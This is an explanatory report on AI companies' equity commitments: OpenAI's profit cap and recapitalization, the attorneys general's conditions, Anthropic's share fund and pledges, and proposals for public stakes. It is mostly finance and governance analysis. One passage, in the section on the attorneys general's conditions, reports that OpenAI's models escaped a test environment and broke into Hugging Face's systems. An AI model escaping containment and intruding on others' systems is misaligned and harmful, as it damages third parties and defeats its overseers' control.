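The profit cap of 2019 was far more precise. It applied to a new for-profit business, controlled by the nonprofit, in which investors and employees would hold stakes. First-round investors' returns were capped at 100 times their investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. A hundredfold return is rare even for a very successful start-up, so the cap would reduce first-round investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most valuable companies in the world. OpenAI said it expected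 this to happen, and Greg Brockman, its president, wrote that if it succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world", as quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*.

OpenAI also tried to protect the promise from the people who stood to gain by weakening it. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a stake in the business. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

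### Who would have been paid first

The nonprofit would be paid last. According to Sacra's *OpenAI capped-profit compensation model*, the earliest investors and employees would collect first, up to their caps, followed by Microsoft.

Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round. Microsoft negotiated its own terms. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, it would receive 75 percent of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered its investment and 49 percent after that. OpenAI has not published the full order of payments, so this outline relies on outside analysts.

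The caps also changed. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, explains that OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each later investor. In 2021, Altman said the multiple was in "single digits". In 2023, The Information and The Economist reported that the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared.

A cap that rises 20 percent a year doubles in just under four years and reaches about six times its starting level in ten. Investors entitled to at most $60 billion in 2025 could have collected up to $370 billion by 2035. If OpenAI's profits grew more slowly than the caps, the nonprofit might never receive any profits above them. If the reports were accurate, OpenAI had weakened the promise, without telling the public, two years before it proposed to remove it.

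### From the 2024 plan to the recapitalization

The dispute over OpenAI's structure grew after the nonprofit's board briefly dismissed Altman in late 2023. In September 2024, news broke that he planned to end the board's control, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In December, OpenAI published a plan for a public benefit corporation to run the business and for the nonprofit to hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

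That plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than any other minority shareholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). Press reports the following month put the nonprofit's proposed stake at about $30 billion, or between 9 and 19 percent of the company, depending on the valuation used.

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, a decision it attributed to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Many people welcomed the announcement as a retreat, but it also confirmed that OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Altman said the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but no longer did now that the field had many strong companies. OpenAI later said that the nonprofit's new stake would be worth more than $100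 billion.

The recapitalization closed on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the company. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, worth about $135 billion, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. All of them can now earn unlimited returns. Before the exchange, the nonprofit had reportedly owned about 2 percent of the business, in addition to its claim to all returns above the caps.

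The terms had improved since December. Obsolete attributes the nonprofit's larger payout to the jump in OpenAI's valuation, which explains most of the increase in dollars. But the nonprofit's share also rose, from between 9 and 19 percent to 26 percent, and a higher valuation can't explain that. A likely reason is pressure from the two attorneys general, who could have sued to stop the deal.

### What the attorneys general required

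The conditions appear in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and in a similar statement from Delaware. The table lists the main conditions and what outsiders knew about compliance when Not For Private Gain checked in September 2026.

| Subject | Condition | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the board | The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them | In force |
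| Separate directors | The head of the safety committee sits only on the Foundation's board, and a second director must do the same within a year | The first part in force, no second director yet designated |
| Safety decisions | On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' money | Written into the corporate charter, but critics doubt that OpenAI follows it |
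| Power to halt a release | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or stop a model's release | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
| Major changes | The Foundation must approve a sale of the company, a change of mission or new voting stock | No known breach |
| Notice | California's attorney general gets 21 days' warning before the Foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or weaker rights for itself | No known event that required notice |
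| Monitoring | Senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company reports publicly on its mission every year | First annual report still to come |

These conditions are much harder to escape than the 2019 promise. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and disputes go to a court in San Francisco. The attorney general may hire experts to review a major change at the Foundation's expense. If OpenAI gave false or incomplete information to get the deal through, the agreement not to object no longer binds the attorney general.

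They also have gaps. Shareholders other than the Foundation can remove up to a third of the company's board in any year by a two-thirds vote. This is not an immediate danger, because as long as the Foundation holds 26 percent and votes against removal, its opponents would need about 90 percent of the other shares. A more serious weakness is that the Foundation's control depends on a special class of stock, which its own board can give up. Most members of that board are also company directors.

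The memorandum requires the company to use the Charter's principles, so the Charter's language about undue concentration of power still applies. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the Charter's commitments are not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where they would need to be to legally bind the company.

The safety conditions faced a hard test in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain considers the company "potentially noncompliant" with the duty to put the mission first, and found no public sign that the safety committee has its own staff. The security failure raises the question of what part-time directors can supervise, though it does not prove that directors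 put profit first. In September, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, according to the Foundation. His appointment would meet the condition on separate directors if he stays off the company's board.

The conditions do not cover how much money the Foundation must give away, how soon, or how small its stake may become. California's attorney general relied on OpenAI's representation that the exchange was financially fair to the nonprofit. Delaware's attorney general hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyse the deal. Not enough of the terms are public for outsiders to repeat that analysis.

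### What the old and new claims would pay

A simple comparison is still possible. Let *V* be the total value that OpenAI ever distributes to its owners, and let *C* be the sum of all the caps, which is the most that investors and employees could have collected between them. Leaving aside its small earlier stake, the nonprofit receives:

- under the profit cap, nothing if *V* is at most *C*, and *V* − *C* if *V* is larger
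- under the recapitalization, 0.26 × *V*

The two claims are worth the same when *V* − *C* = 0.26*V*, or *V* = *C* ÷ 0.74, which is about 1.35 times the sum of the caps. The new stake pays more than the old claim only when *V* is below that point.

OpenAI has never disclosed *C*, so any figure for it is an assumption. The finance columnist Matt Levine estimated it at about $272 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites this estimate in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* but thinks it was too low even then, and OpenAI has raised much more money since. If all the caps had started at Levine's figure and risen by 20 percent a year, they would have passed $1 trillion in a little over seven years. The table therefore uses both $272 billion and $1 trillion.

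| Total value distributed (*V*) | Profit cap, assuming *C* is $272 billion | Profit cap, assuming *C* is $1 trillion | 26 percent stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | Nothing | $78 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.73 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The break-even point is about $368 billion with the lower assumption and $1.35 trillion with the higher one.

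In the first row, the company does reasonably well, and the nonprofit's stake is worth more because it no longer has to wait for everyone else to be paid. In the last row, the company earns an extreme windfall. Under the profit cap, investors would already have reached their limits, and every further dollar would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the nonprofit gets only 26 cents of each dollar, with the other 74 going to Microsoft, employees and other investors.

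The secrecy of the caps matters most in the middle row. At $1 trillion, the nonprofit has lost $468 billion in the exchange if Levine was right, but has gained $260 billion if the caps added up to $1 trillion. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the caps.

The old claim could be worth more than the stake on average even if it would probably pay nothing. Suppose the caps total $1 trillion, and OpenAI has a 90 percent chance of distributing $500 billion and a 10 percent chance of distributing $10 trillion. The old claim would pay only in the second case, but its average value would be $900 billion. The stake would pay in both cases, with an average value of $377 billion. The two averages would be equal if the chance of the $10 trillion outcome fell to about 2 percent.

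A charity might still reasonably prefer the stake, because a certain $130 billion can fund a great deal of medical research without waiting on a small chance of $9 trillion. Shares the Foundation already owns are also harder to take away than payments due under a profit cap. Jan Leike warned that a company facing an enormous bill under a windfall clause could spend almost as much to avoid it, and the same applies to a profit cap.

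But OpenAI designed the cap for an extreme windfall, which is also when the most people are likely to have lost their wages to AI. The cap would have paid the most when the public most needed the money, while the stake leaves nearly three quarters of the windfall with private owners.

### Dilution and the right to more shares

OpenAI dilutes the 26 percent stake whenever it issues new shares to raise money or pay staff. This can happen quickly. According to OpenAI, Microsoft's holding would have been 32.5 percent, rather than about 27, without the recent funding rounds.

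Fahrutdinov reports that OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If the valuation includes the new money and all of it bought new shares, those shares make up about 14 percent of the company, and the Foundation's stake falls from 26 percent to about 22.3 percent. The Foundation does not immediately lose money, because it owns a smaller part of a company with more cash. But its share of a later $10 trillion would be $2.23 trillion instead of $2.6 trillion.

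Raising money would also have weakened the nonprofit's old claim. If those investors had put in $122 billion with returns capped at five times their investment, *C* would have risen by $610 billion, and the nonprofit would have had to wait until they had collected it.

The Foundation's warrant works in the other direction, giving it extra stock if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold by the end of 15 years. The further the price exceeds that level, the more stock it gets. OpenAI calls the extra equity "significant" but has not said how much it could be. Obsolete cites a report in The Information that the warrant could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI were valued at $5 trillion.

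That would help considerably but would not restore the old claim. If the company were worth $5 trillion, a 26 percent stake would be worth $1.3 trillion. Even if the warrant added $500 billion, the total would be $1.8 trillion, less than half of the $4 trillion the cap would have paid with *C* at $1 trillion. At a valuation of $10 trillion, the Foundation would need to own 90 percent of the company to match the cap.

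Not For Private Gain raises a different concern about the warrant. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release, but the warrant pays the Foundation a large bonus if the company grows tenfold before a deadline. This gives the Foundation a financial reason to favour speed when its job is to be cautious. The profit cap had this problem too, since it paid only after enormous growth, but it had no deadline.

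### What the Foundation has received and given away

The Foundation's 2025 tax filing, which the New York Times reported on December 1, 2026, is the best evidence of what the exchange has delivered so far. The Foundation's $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 consisted of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

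Both parts of the $167 billion are estimates, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange. The warrant's value is especially uncertain because it depends on the share price in 2040.

Nearly all of the $41 million in grants for 2025 came from a single round. In December, the Foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits, whose work includes technology training for young people and mental health support for veterans (see Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025)). The average grant was about $195,000. OpenAI had announced the fund behind these grants in September, before the recapitalization closed, so the grants are weak evidence of how the Foundation would use its new wealth.

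Because the Foundation held its new stake for only about nine weeks of 2025, its assets averaged roughly $29 billion over the year. The grants were about 0.14 percent of that average. They were also more than five times what OpenAI gave in 2024, which was $7.5 million according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

Giving increased sharply in 2026, after the Foundation made its first full-time hires in March. IT之家 reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to early December but had paid out only part of that amount. An approved grant is a firmer commitment than a press release, but recipients may receive the money over several years.

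The largest figure, a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, is still a plan. Taylor announced it at the recapitalization as the Foundation's initial focus. The Foundation set no deadline, and OpenAI declined to give the Chronicle of Philanthropy a timeline. If the Foundation kept approving grants at the 2026 pace of about $1.5 billion a year, it would take nearly 17 years to reach $25 billion.

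No law requires the OpenAI Foundation to give its money away faster. American tax law requires a private foundation, which typically gets its money from one family or company, to pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year. Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, and public charities have no such minimum. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Aprill explains why it still qualifies as a public charity, despite the suggestion that the recapitalization changed its status.

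Five percent of $167 billion would be about $8.4 billion a year, more than five times the 2026 pace. To pay out that much, the Foundation would have to sell shares or give them away. Selling might be difficult while OpenAI remains private, and Fahrutdinov notes that demand for its shares in private trading fell sharply in early 2026. Private foundations also generally may not own more than 20 percent of a business's voting stock, including what insiders hold. A rule that made the Foundation pay out more could therefore threaten its control of the company.

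Some of the spending may replace money OpenAI would have spent anyway. In June 2026, the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Not For Private Gain observes that Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to support the same project with corporate funds. If OpenAI's commercial arm would otherwise have paid, the grant saved its shareholders money and added nothing for workers.

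Grants are also only one way a nonprofit can serve its purpose. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting scholar quoted by Fortune (2026), warns that tax forms are a poor measure of OpenAI's charitable work, because it matters just as much whether the product itself serves humanity. That is fair, but a company can make the same claim for any useful product without a pledge.

### The argument over the price

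OpenAI's best argument for the restructuring is that it gives the nonprofit money sooner. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had net assets of only $14 million at the end of 2024, according to OpenAI's tax filing, and might have waited decades for more. It can now pay for medical research and defences against the misuse of AI early enough for them to matter. This benefit is real, but it depends on the Foundation spending the money. Altman said in 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year, and the Foundation had by then approved grants worth less than 1 percent of its assets.

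OpenAI also argues that it needed the change to raise money. In his letter, Altman mentions hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and perhaps eventually trillions. Some investors made their funding conditional on a new structure. SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025) reports that $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on OpenAI completing the restructuring.

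Mowshowitz replies that OpenAI could have offered new investors uncapped shares and left the old caps alone. He doubts that people who had invested at valuations below $200 billion would have demanded their money back from a company worth $500 billion. This argument is strong for the early investors but weaker for SoftBank, which had not yet handed over the $22.5 billion, and for Microsoft, which could block the deal.

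Even if the critics are wrong and the recapitalization did make OpenAI more valuable, the increase would have to be very large to justify the exchange in the best outcomes. If the caps total $1 trillion and OpenAI would have distributed $3 trillion under the old structure, the nonprofit would have received $2 trillion. A 26 percent stake pays that much only if the total rises to $7.7 trillion. If OpenAI would have distributed $1.2 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $200 billion, and the stake is worth more than that even if the total falls by a third.

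Critics mainly complain that the nonprofit sold the public's claim on OpenAI's profits for too little. Fortune (2025) summarizes the complaint as a risk that profits meant for charity will go to investors, cofounders and employees. Mowshowitz estimates the loss at more than $250 billion, possibly more than $500 billion, and calls it theft. The Midas Project, a watchdog group he quotes, says the nonprofit may have transferred more of the public's value to private interests than any other charity in history.

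Losses of that size are plausible if the caps were near Levine's estimate, but if the caps were much higher, the table shows a gain for the nonprofit at $1 trillion. "Theft" also goes too far for an exchange that two attorneys general reviewed, one of them with its own financial adviser. The critics have a stronger case when they say that OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show that the price was fair. The directors who unanimously accepted the price on the nonprofit's behalf also had to consider the future of the company paying it.

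Obsolete argues that the caps would have affected investors only if OpenAI did extraordinarily well, so investors had little reason to want them gone unless they thought this was a real possibility. Altman's explanation, that several companies now share the field, suggests the opposite, since competition makes an extreme windfall for any one of them less likely. Investors may simply have wanted ordinary stock that they could value and sell on a public market, but keeping the caps would have cost them very little if the caps were so unlikely to matter.

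California handled such exchanges differently in the 1990s, when nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The state made them preserve their charitable assets, and the money went to new foundations with separate boards. By contrast, Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, OpenAI and its Foundation are tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles".

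The Foundation's wealth is also tied to a single company. Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, wants the Foundation to sell some of its shares and buy other assets in case AI valuations fall. The Foundation could do this without giving up the special stock that lets it appoint directors. But it would receive a smaller share of any windfall, and the other shareholders could more easily reach the two-thirds vote they need to remove a director.

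## Valuing Anthropic's share fund and founders' pledges

Anthropic's pledges, like the OpenAI Foundation's endowment, consist almost entirely of stock in a single company. But Anthropic's stock has traded on the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026, so anyone can look up its price. The company set the price at $83 a share the evening before (Anthropic, 2026). Trading opened at $111.50, and the price had fallen to $87.64 by the close on November 23, according to Canelakes.

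Anthropic says it is dedicating roughly 20 percent of its shares to the public good, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). That figure combines the Public Benefit Fund, the company's match of employee donations and the pledge by its seven cofounders. Dollar totals in the press differ partly because they cover different commitments. TechCrunch's estimate of $156 billion excludes the cofounders' pledge, while the Associated Press's $112 billion is for that pledge alone.

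### Three channels for giving

| | Public Benefit Fund | Employee donations and match | Cofounders' pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | 846.8 million shares | About 240 million shares from employees and 560 million from the company (estimates) | 80 percent of about 1.69 billion shares |
| Legal status | Shares transferred to a company that Anthropic owns | A company plan with written terms | Not legally binding |
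| Who picks the recipients | Anthropic's board, and later four managers | Each employee | Each cofounder |
| When shares can move | No timetable | After a lockup of up to 180 days for most holders | After a lockup of up to 365 days, with some shares free at about 180 |
| Delivered so far | No distributions announced | At least 58.6 million matching shares issued | No total disclosed |

A lockup is an agreement not to sell shares for a set period after a listing. Both lockups could end early, depending on when Anthropic publishes certain quarterly results.

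In October, Anthropic made its contribution to the fund subject to stockholder approval. The final prospectus reports that the transfer is complete, according to 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、株式5％を「公益基金」に拠出 株価が5割上がるごとに最大2％追加* (2026).

The fund's shares made up 5 percent of the company as of June 30, counting all shares that options and convertible notes could create. Anthropic then sold about 1.1 billion new shares to the public, which cut the fund's portion to about 4.7 percent. A private sale to suppliers reduced it slightly further.

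Under its employee programme, Anthropic matches share pledges three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, and the employee's chosen causes should eventually receive stock worth $332,000 at the listing price. About half the staff take part. 日本時事新聞 reports that the programme cost Anthropic $2.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about 6 percent of its operating expenses. Other shareholders bear this cost through dilution.

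The cofounders' pledge is the largest of the three but the least certain, because each cofounder can revoke it. Its timing, amounts and recipients may depend on tax, the market and each cofounder's circumstances.

### Turning shares into dollars

A promise of shares can be valued with a short formula:

value today = number of shares × price × probability of delivery × (1 − selling discount)

The formula does not discount for time, unlike the earlier calculation for a windfall clause, which pays cash. Today's share price already discounts the share's future value, so a share that arrives in five years is worth about as much today as one that arrives now. Large dividends in the meantime would make the later share worth less, but Anthropic plans to pay none (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*).

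Like most headlines, the table multiplies shares by price and leaves out the other two terms. Amounts are in billions of dollars. The employee figures use share counts derived from TechCrunch's estimates at $95 a share, which Canelakes cites.

| | Shares | At $83 | At $87.64 | At $124.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 70.3 | 74.2 | 105.4 |
| Employees' pledged shares | 242 million | 20.1 | 21.2 | 30.1 |
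| Company match | 558 million | 46.3 | 48.9 | 69.5 |
| Cofounders' pledge | 1,352 million | 112.2 | 118.5 | 168.3 |
| Total | 3.0 billion | 249 | 263 | 373 |

Each $1 increase in the share price adds about $3 billion to the total. The fall from $111.50 to $87.64 therefore removed about $72 billion in three trading days, although nobody had broken a promise. The number of shares is a better measure because it changes only when someone gives more or less.

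The total also assumes that charities could sell all the shares at the market price. Anthropic's public offering, the largest on record, totaled 1.127 billion shares at its close (Anthropic, 2026). The pledges cover more than two and a half times as many. Anthropic warns investors that the price could fall if charities sell the founders' donated shares.

The likelihood that the promised shares arrive usually affects the pledge's value more than the selling discount does. If charities lose 10 percent of the value by selling large blocks, the cofounders' pledge is worth about $71 billion at the listing price if 70 percent of the shares arrive, and about $30 billion if only 30 percent do. The 70 and 30 percent figures are assumptions, and the record of similar promises is the best guide to which is more realistic.

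### Counting only completed transfers

A stricter method counts only the shares that have already moved, which are the fund's 846.8 million and the matching shares the company has issued. 日本時事新聞 reports 30.6 million matching shares for the first quarter of 2026 and about 28 million since the end of September. Together, the fund's shares and the matching shares are worth about $75 billion at $83 a share, $79 billion at $87.64 and $113 billion at $124.50. That is roughly 30 percent of the headline total.

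But Anthropic still owns the fund. Excluding it leaves only the 58.6 million matching shares, worth $4.9 billion, $5.1 billion and $7.3 billion at the three prices, or about 2 percent of the headline figure. This is a minimum because it omits employees' own completed gifts and any matching shares from other periods. Some of the matching shares may also be in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for giving money to working charities.

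Anthropic has separately committed $400 million to other projects:

- $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs.
- $150 million for Claude Corps, a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Anthropic will pay the fellows and offer at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each and free use of Claude, Fortune reports.
- $50 million for San Francisco Bay Area nonprofits through 2027, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a winter shelter and two other local causes.

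These commitments equal about half a percent of the fund's value. Claude Corps also introduces hundreds of organizations to Anthropic's product, so it is partly marketing.

The Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic's cofounders could do something similar once their lockup ends, even if they have not yet decided which causes to support.

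### What it means for Anthropic to own the fund

Anthropic is the sole owner of the fund, a limited liability company (LLC), so it can normally rewrite the fund's rules and replace its managers. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors would probably try to claim the fund's assets. Accountants generally treat a parent company's shares held by its own subsidiary as if nobody held them, so the transfer costs other shareholders little until the fund sells the shares or gives them away.

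The fund therefore differs from the completed transfer to an independent trustee described earlier. No outside trustee has a duty to resist a future board that wants the shares back, and no charity yet has a right to them. An attorney general would also have much less to enforce than if Anthropic had given the shares to a charity.

Anthropic's board decides on distributions until it approves separate rules for the fund. Four managers will then make the decisions: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei, the president; Jack Clark, another cofounder; and Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Shah also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which works in poorer countries and could be a natural candidate for a grant. The rules should at least require managers to recuse themselves when the fund considers an organization they lead.

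Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months. It says it chose an LLC over a charity because an LLC makes it easier to switch between forms of giving. This is reasonable, since an American charity might struggle to justify payments to people who have lost well-paid jobs but are not poor, whereas an LLC can pay anyone.

The same flexibility also means the fund is not bound by the rules that protect charitable money. A private foundation with $74 billion would have to pay out about $3.7 billion a year, while the fund does not have to pay out anything. Anthropic could add safeguards and keep much of the flexibility by putting some of the shares in an independent trust, or by giving outsiders a majority of the managers' votes.

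Anthropic has also said nobody will use the fund's equity for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. This limit is valuable, though the company set it for itself. It should also cover cash from any shares the fund sells. It does not apply to the founders' or employees' donations, or to the company's other money.

Anthropic has given $40 million of that other money to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) says the group may not use the donations to influence the election of any candidate.

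### How the fund could grow

The board can first add as much as 2 percent of the company to the fund when the share price reaches $124.50, 50 percent above the listing price. Each later milestone is 50 percent higher than the last, so the next two are $186.75 and about $280.

The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of 120 consecutive trading days, and its average price over the last ten days before the contribution must also be above it. From $87.64, the price would have to rise about 42 percent to reach the milestone.

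At $124.50, an extra 2 percent would be worth about $45 billion and bring the fund to about $150 billion. If the price rose tenfold to $830, it would pass five milestones, and the fund could own up to about 15 percent of a company worth around $15 trillion.

The board can decline to contribute at any milestone, so the public has no right to this growth. The test also uses the share price, although Anthropic's October announcement referred to the company's value. If Anthropic issued shares to buy other businesses, its total value could rise 50 percent without the share price reaching a milestone.

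### Arguments for and against

The best argument for the pledges is their size. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, and the headline total at $87.64 is more than 40 percent of that. Even if only a small part is given, it could pay for a great deal of medical care or support for displaced workers. Anthropic also set aside the fund's shares before listing, when it could have kept them for staff or future investors. It compares its milestones to the way technology companies often reward executives with more shares as the company grows, except that the extra shares go to the public good.

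Paying in shares also offers some protection against the harm Anthropic expects AI to cause. According to Prior (2026), in *Anthropic (ANTH.PVT) Pledges 5% Equity To Public Benefit*, Clark describes the fund as partly a hedge against AI displacing much of the workforce. If Anthropic's own models replace many workers, its stock will probably be worth more just as those workers need help. But the hedge fails if a rival's models replace them, because workers could lose their wages while Anthropic's shares lose most of their value. A fund that held stock in several AI companies would protect workers better.

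Critics object most strongly that insiders choose the causes. Pollard reports that some observers expect the biggest funding increases to go to groups connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. One such group pays for research on wild animal welfare. That may be an excellent use of money, but a call-centre worker who has lost a job to Claude might well prefer another. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, says at least one cofounder will give to Trump Accounts, a government savings programme for children. Supporting a variety of causes gives some protection against any single donor's taste, but the worker still has no say in which ones are chosen.

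David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, says that committing equity is easier than putting it to good use, and that he will wait to see what Anthropic does. That seems fair, since the fund has not announced any grants yet.

The founders can give the money away without losing much influence. According to Sataua, a cofounder can give away 98 percent of the stock held at the listing and still help decide how to vote the founders' controlling share. Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities, according to filing documents reported in Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026).

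The fund gains no votes because it holds Class N shares, which normally carry none, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These shares generally become ordinary voting shares when an unrelated party acquires them, so a charity would get a small vote if the fund gave it shares rather than cash.

### What other AI companies have promised

The OpenAI Foundation's original 26 percent stake was more than five times the portion in Anthropic's fund, and it is better protected because a separate charity holds it. But to get that stake, the Foundation had to give up its claim under the profit cap, while Anthropic's fund did not replace any charity's earlier claim.

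Elon Musk's xAI, now part of the rocket company SpaceX, has no comparable fund. Musk argued that companies should give shares directly to people, and said he would give every American child one SpaceX share in 2027. Prior puts the total at about $10 billion, or $135 for each of 73 million children. Anthropic's fund, divided the same way, would be worth about $960 per child at the listing price. Musk's plan would let families decide how to use the money, but so far it is only a public statement.

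Google DeepMind and Meta appear to have made no comparable promise, and neither had signed a windfall clause by January 2025. Google DeepMind has no publicly traded shares, so a pledge of listed stock would have to come from its parent, Alphabet. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and his wife, Priscilla Chan, promised in 2015 to give away 99 percent of their Facebook shares during their lives, but that personal pledge does not bind the company.

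## Comparing voluntary gifts of equity with compulsory public stakes

Sam Altman proposed taxing companies in shares about four years before he first raised the idea of giving the government a stake in OpenAI. Under the plan in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), large American companies would give a national fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year, and landowners would pay the fund 2.5 percent of their land's value in cash. Altman put the value of American companies at about $50 trillion, so the share tax could have raised up to $1.25 trillion in its first year.

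If a company paid the small yearly tax in new shares and the fund kept them all, the fund would own nearly 5 percent of the company after two years and about 22 percent after ten. By 2026, OpenAI was discussing a single gift of 5 percent. The tax would also have covered every large company, while gifts come only from willing ones.

### From a tax to a gift

In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a set of policy ideas that included a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, giving every citizen a stake in the growth. In a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, OpenAI left governments and AI companies to decide together where the fund's first assets would come from.

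That leaves out the most important term, which is who pays for the shares. The companies' owners bear the cost if the shares are donated, but if the government buys them at the market price, the owners give up nothing and taxpayers take the risk. According to Prospect, economists on the left and right warn that a government already running a deficit would have to borrow the money. Citizens would then gain only if the shares earned more than the interest on the debt.

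The Decoder reports that Altman first raised the idea of a government stake in 2025. In June 2026, President Trump told reporters he would soon meet AI companies to discuss a plan in which the public "essentially becomes a partner", according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026).

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed donating 5 percent of the company to the government. The stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion (The Next Web, *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn*, 2026). OpenAI also wanted other leading American developers to put the same percentage into a shared fund. It is unclear from the reports whether the shares would carry votes. If they did, the OpenAI Foundation would have to approve them under the conditions that the attorneys general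 set in 2025.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who called them very preliminary, and adds that a deal would probably require an act of Congress. That requirement would weaken the usual case for voluntary promises. O'Keefe and colleagues preferred a windfall clause to a tax partly because a clause requires persuading only companies, but this gift would probably require persuading Congress as well.

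No agreement appears to have followed by early December. The Congressional Research Service noted in late August that nobody had released details of Trump's discussions as of July, according to IANS (2026).

The other companies have not accepted OpenAI's terms either. The Financial Times named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible participants, but Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* found no sign that they had agreed and cited a CNBC report that Anthropic and the administration had not discussed a stake. Anthropic has supported the general idea of national funds that own part of the AI industry. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that taxes on the relevant companies could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. In October, Anthropic set aside 5 percent of its shares, but in a fund it owns.

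### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to make the transfer compulsory and ten times as large. On June 18, 2026, he introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate. Its main terms are as follows:

- **Who pays:** any company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced robotics or large AI models. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them.
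- **What they pay:** enough newly issued stock to give the fund half of every class of shares.
- **Who runs the fund:** seven commissioners, whom the president would choose from lists drawn up by congressional leaders and the Senate would confirm. No more than four could belong to one party.
- **What the commissioners control:** the votes attached to the shares, and as many board seats as those votes can win.
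- **What the public receives:** up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year, for cash payments and for services such as health care, education and housing.

The definition covers companies that a windfall clause signed only by AI developers would miss, including chip makers such as NVIDIA. Directors who represent the fund could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead of the company's profits, and shareholders could not sue them for it.

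Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### Why half the company takes 100 new shares

A company with 100 shares has to issue 100 more to give a public fund half ownership, as the American Action Forum explains in *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill. Issuing 50 would give the fund only a third, because the total would rise to 150. After the company issues 100, someone who held 10 of the original shares still has 10, but their stake falls from 10 percent to 5 percent.

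A company with *N* shares that gives away a fraction *f* of itself by issuing new shares must issue *N* × *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) of them. A 5 percent gift requires about 5.3 new shares for every 100 existing ones.

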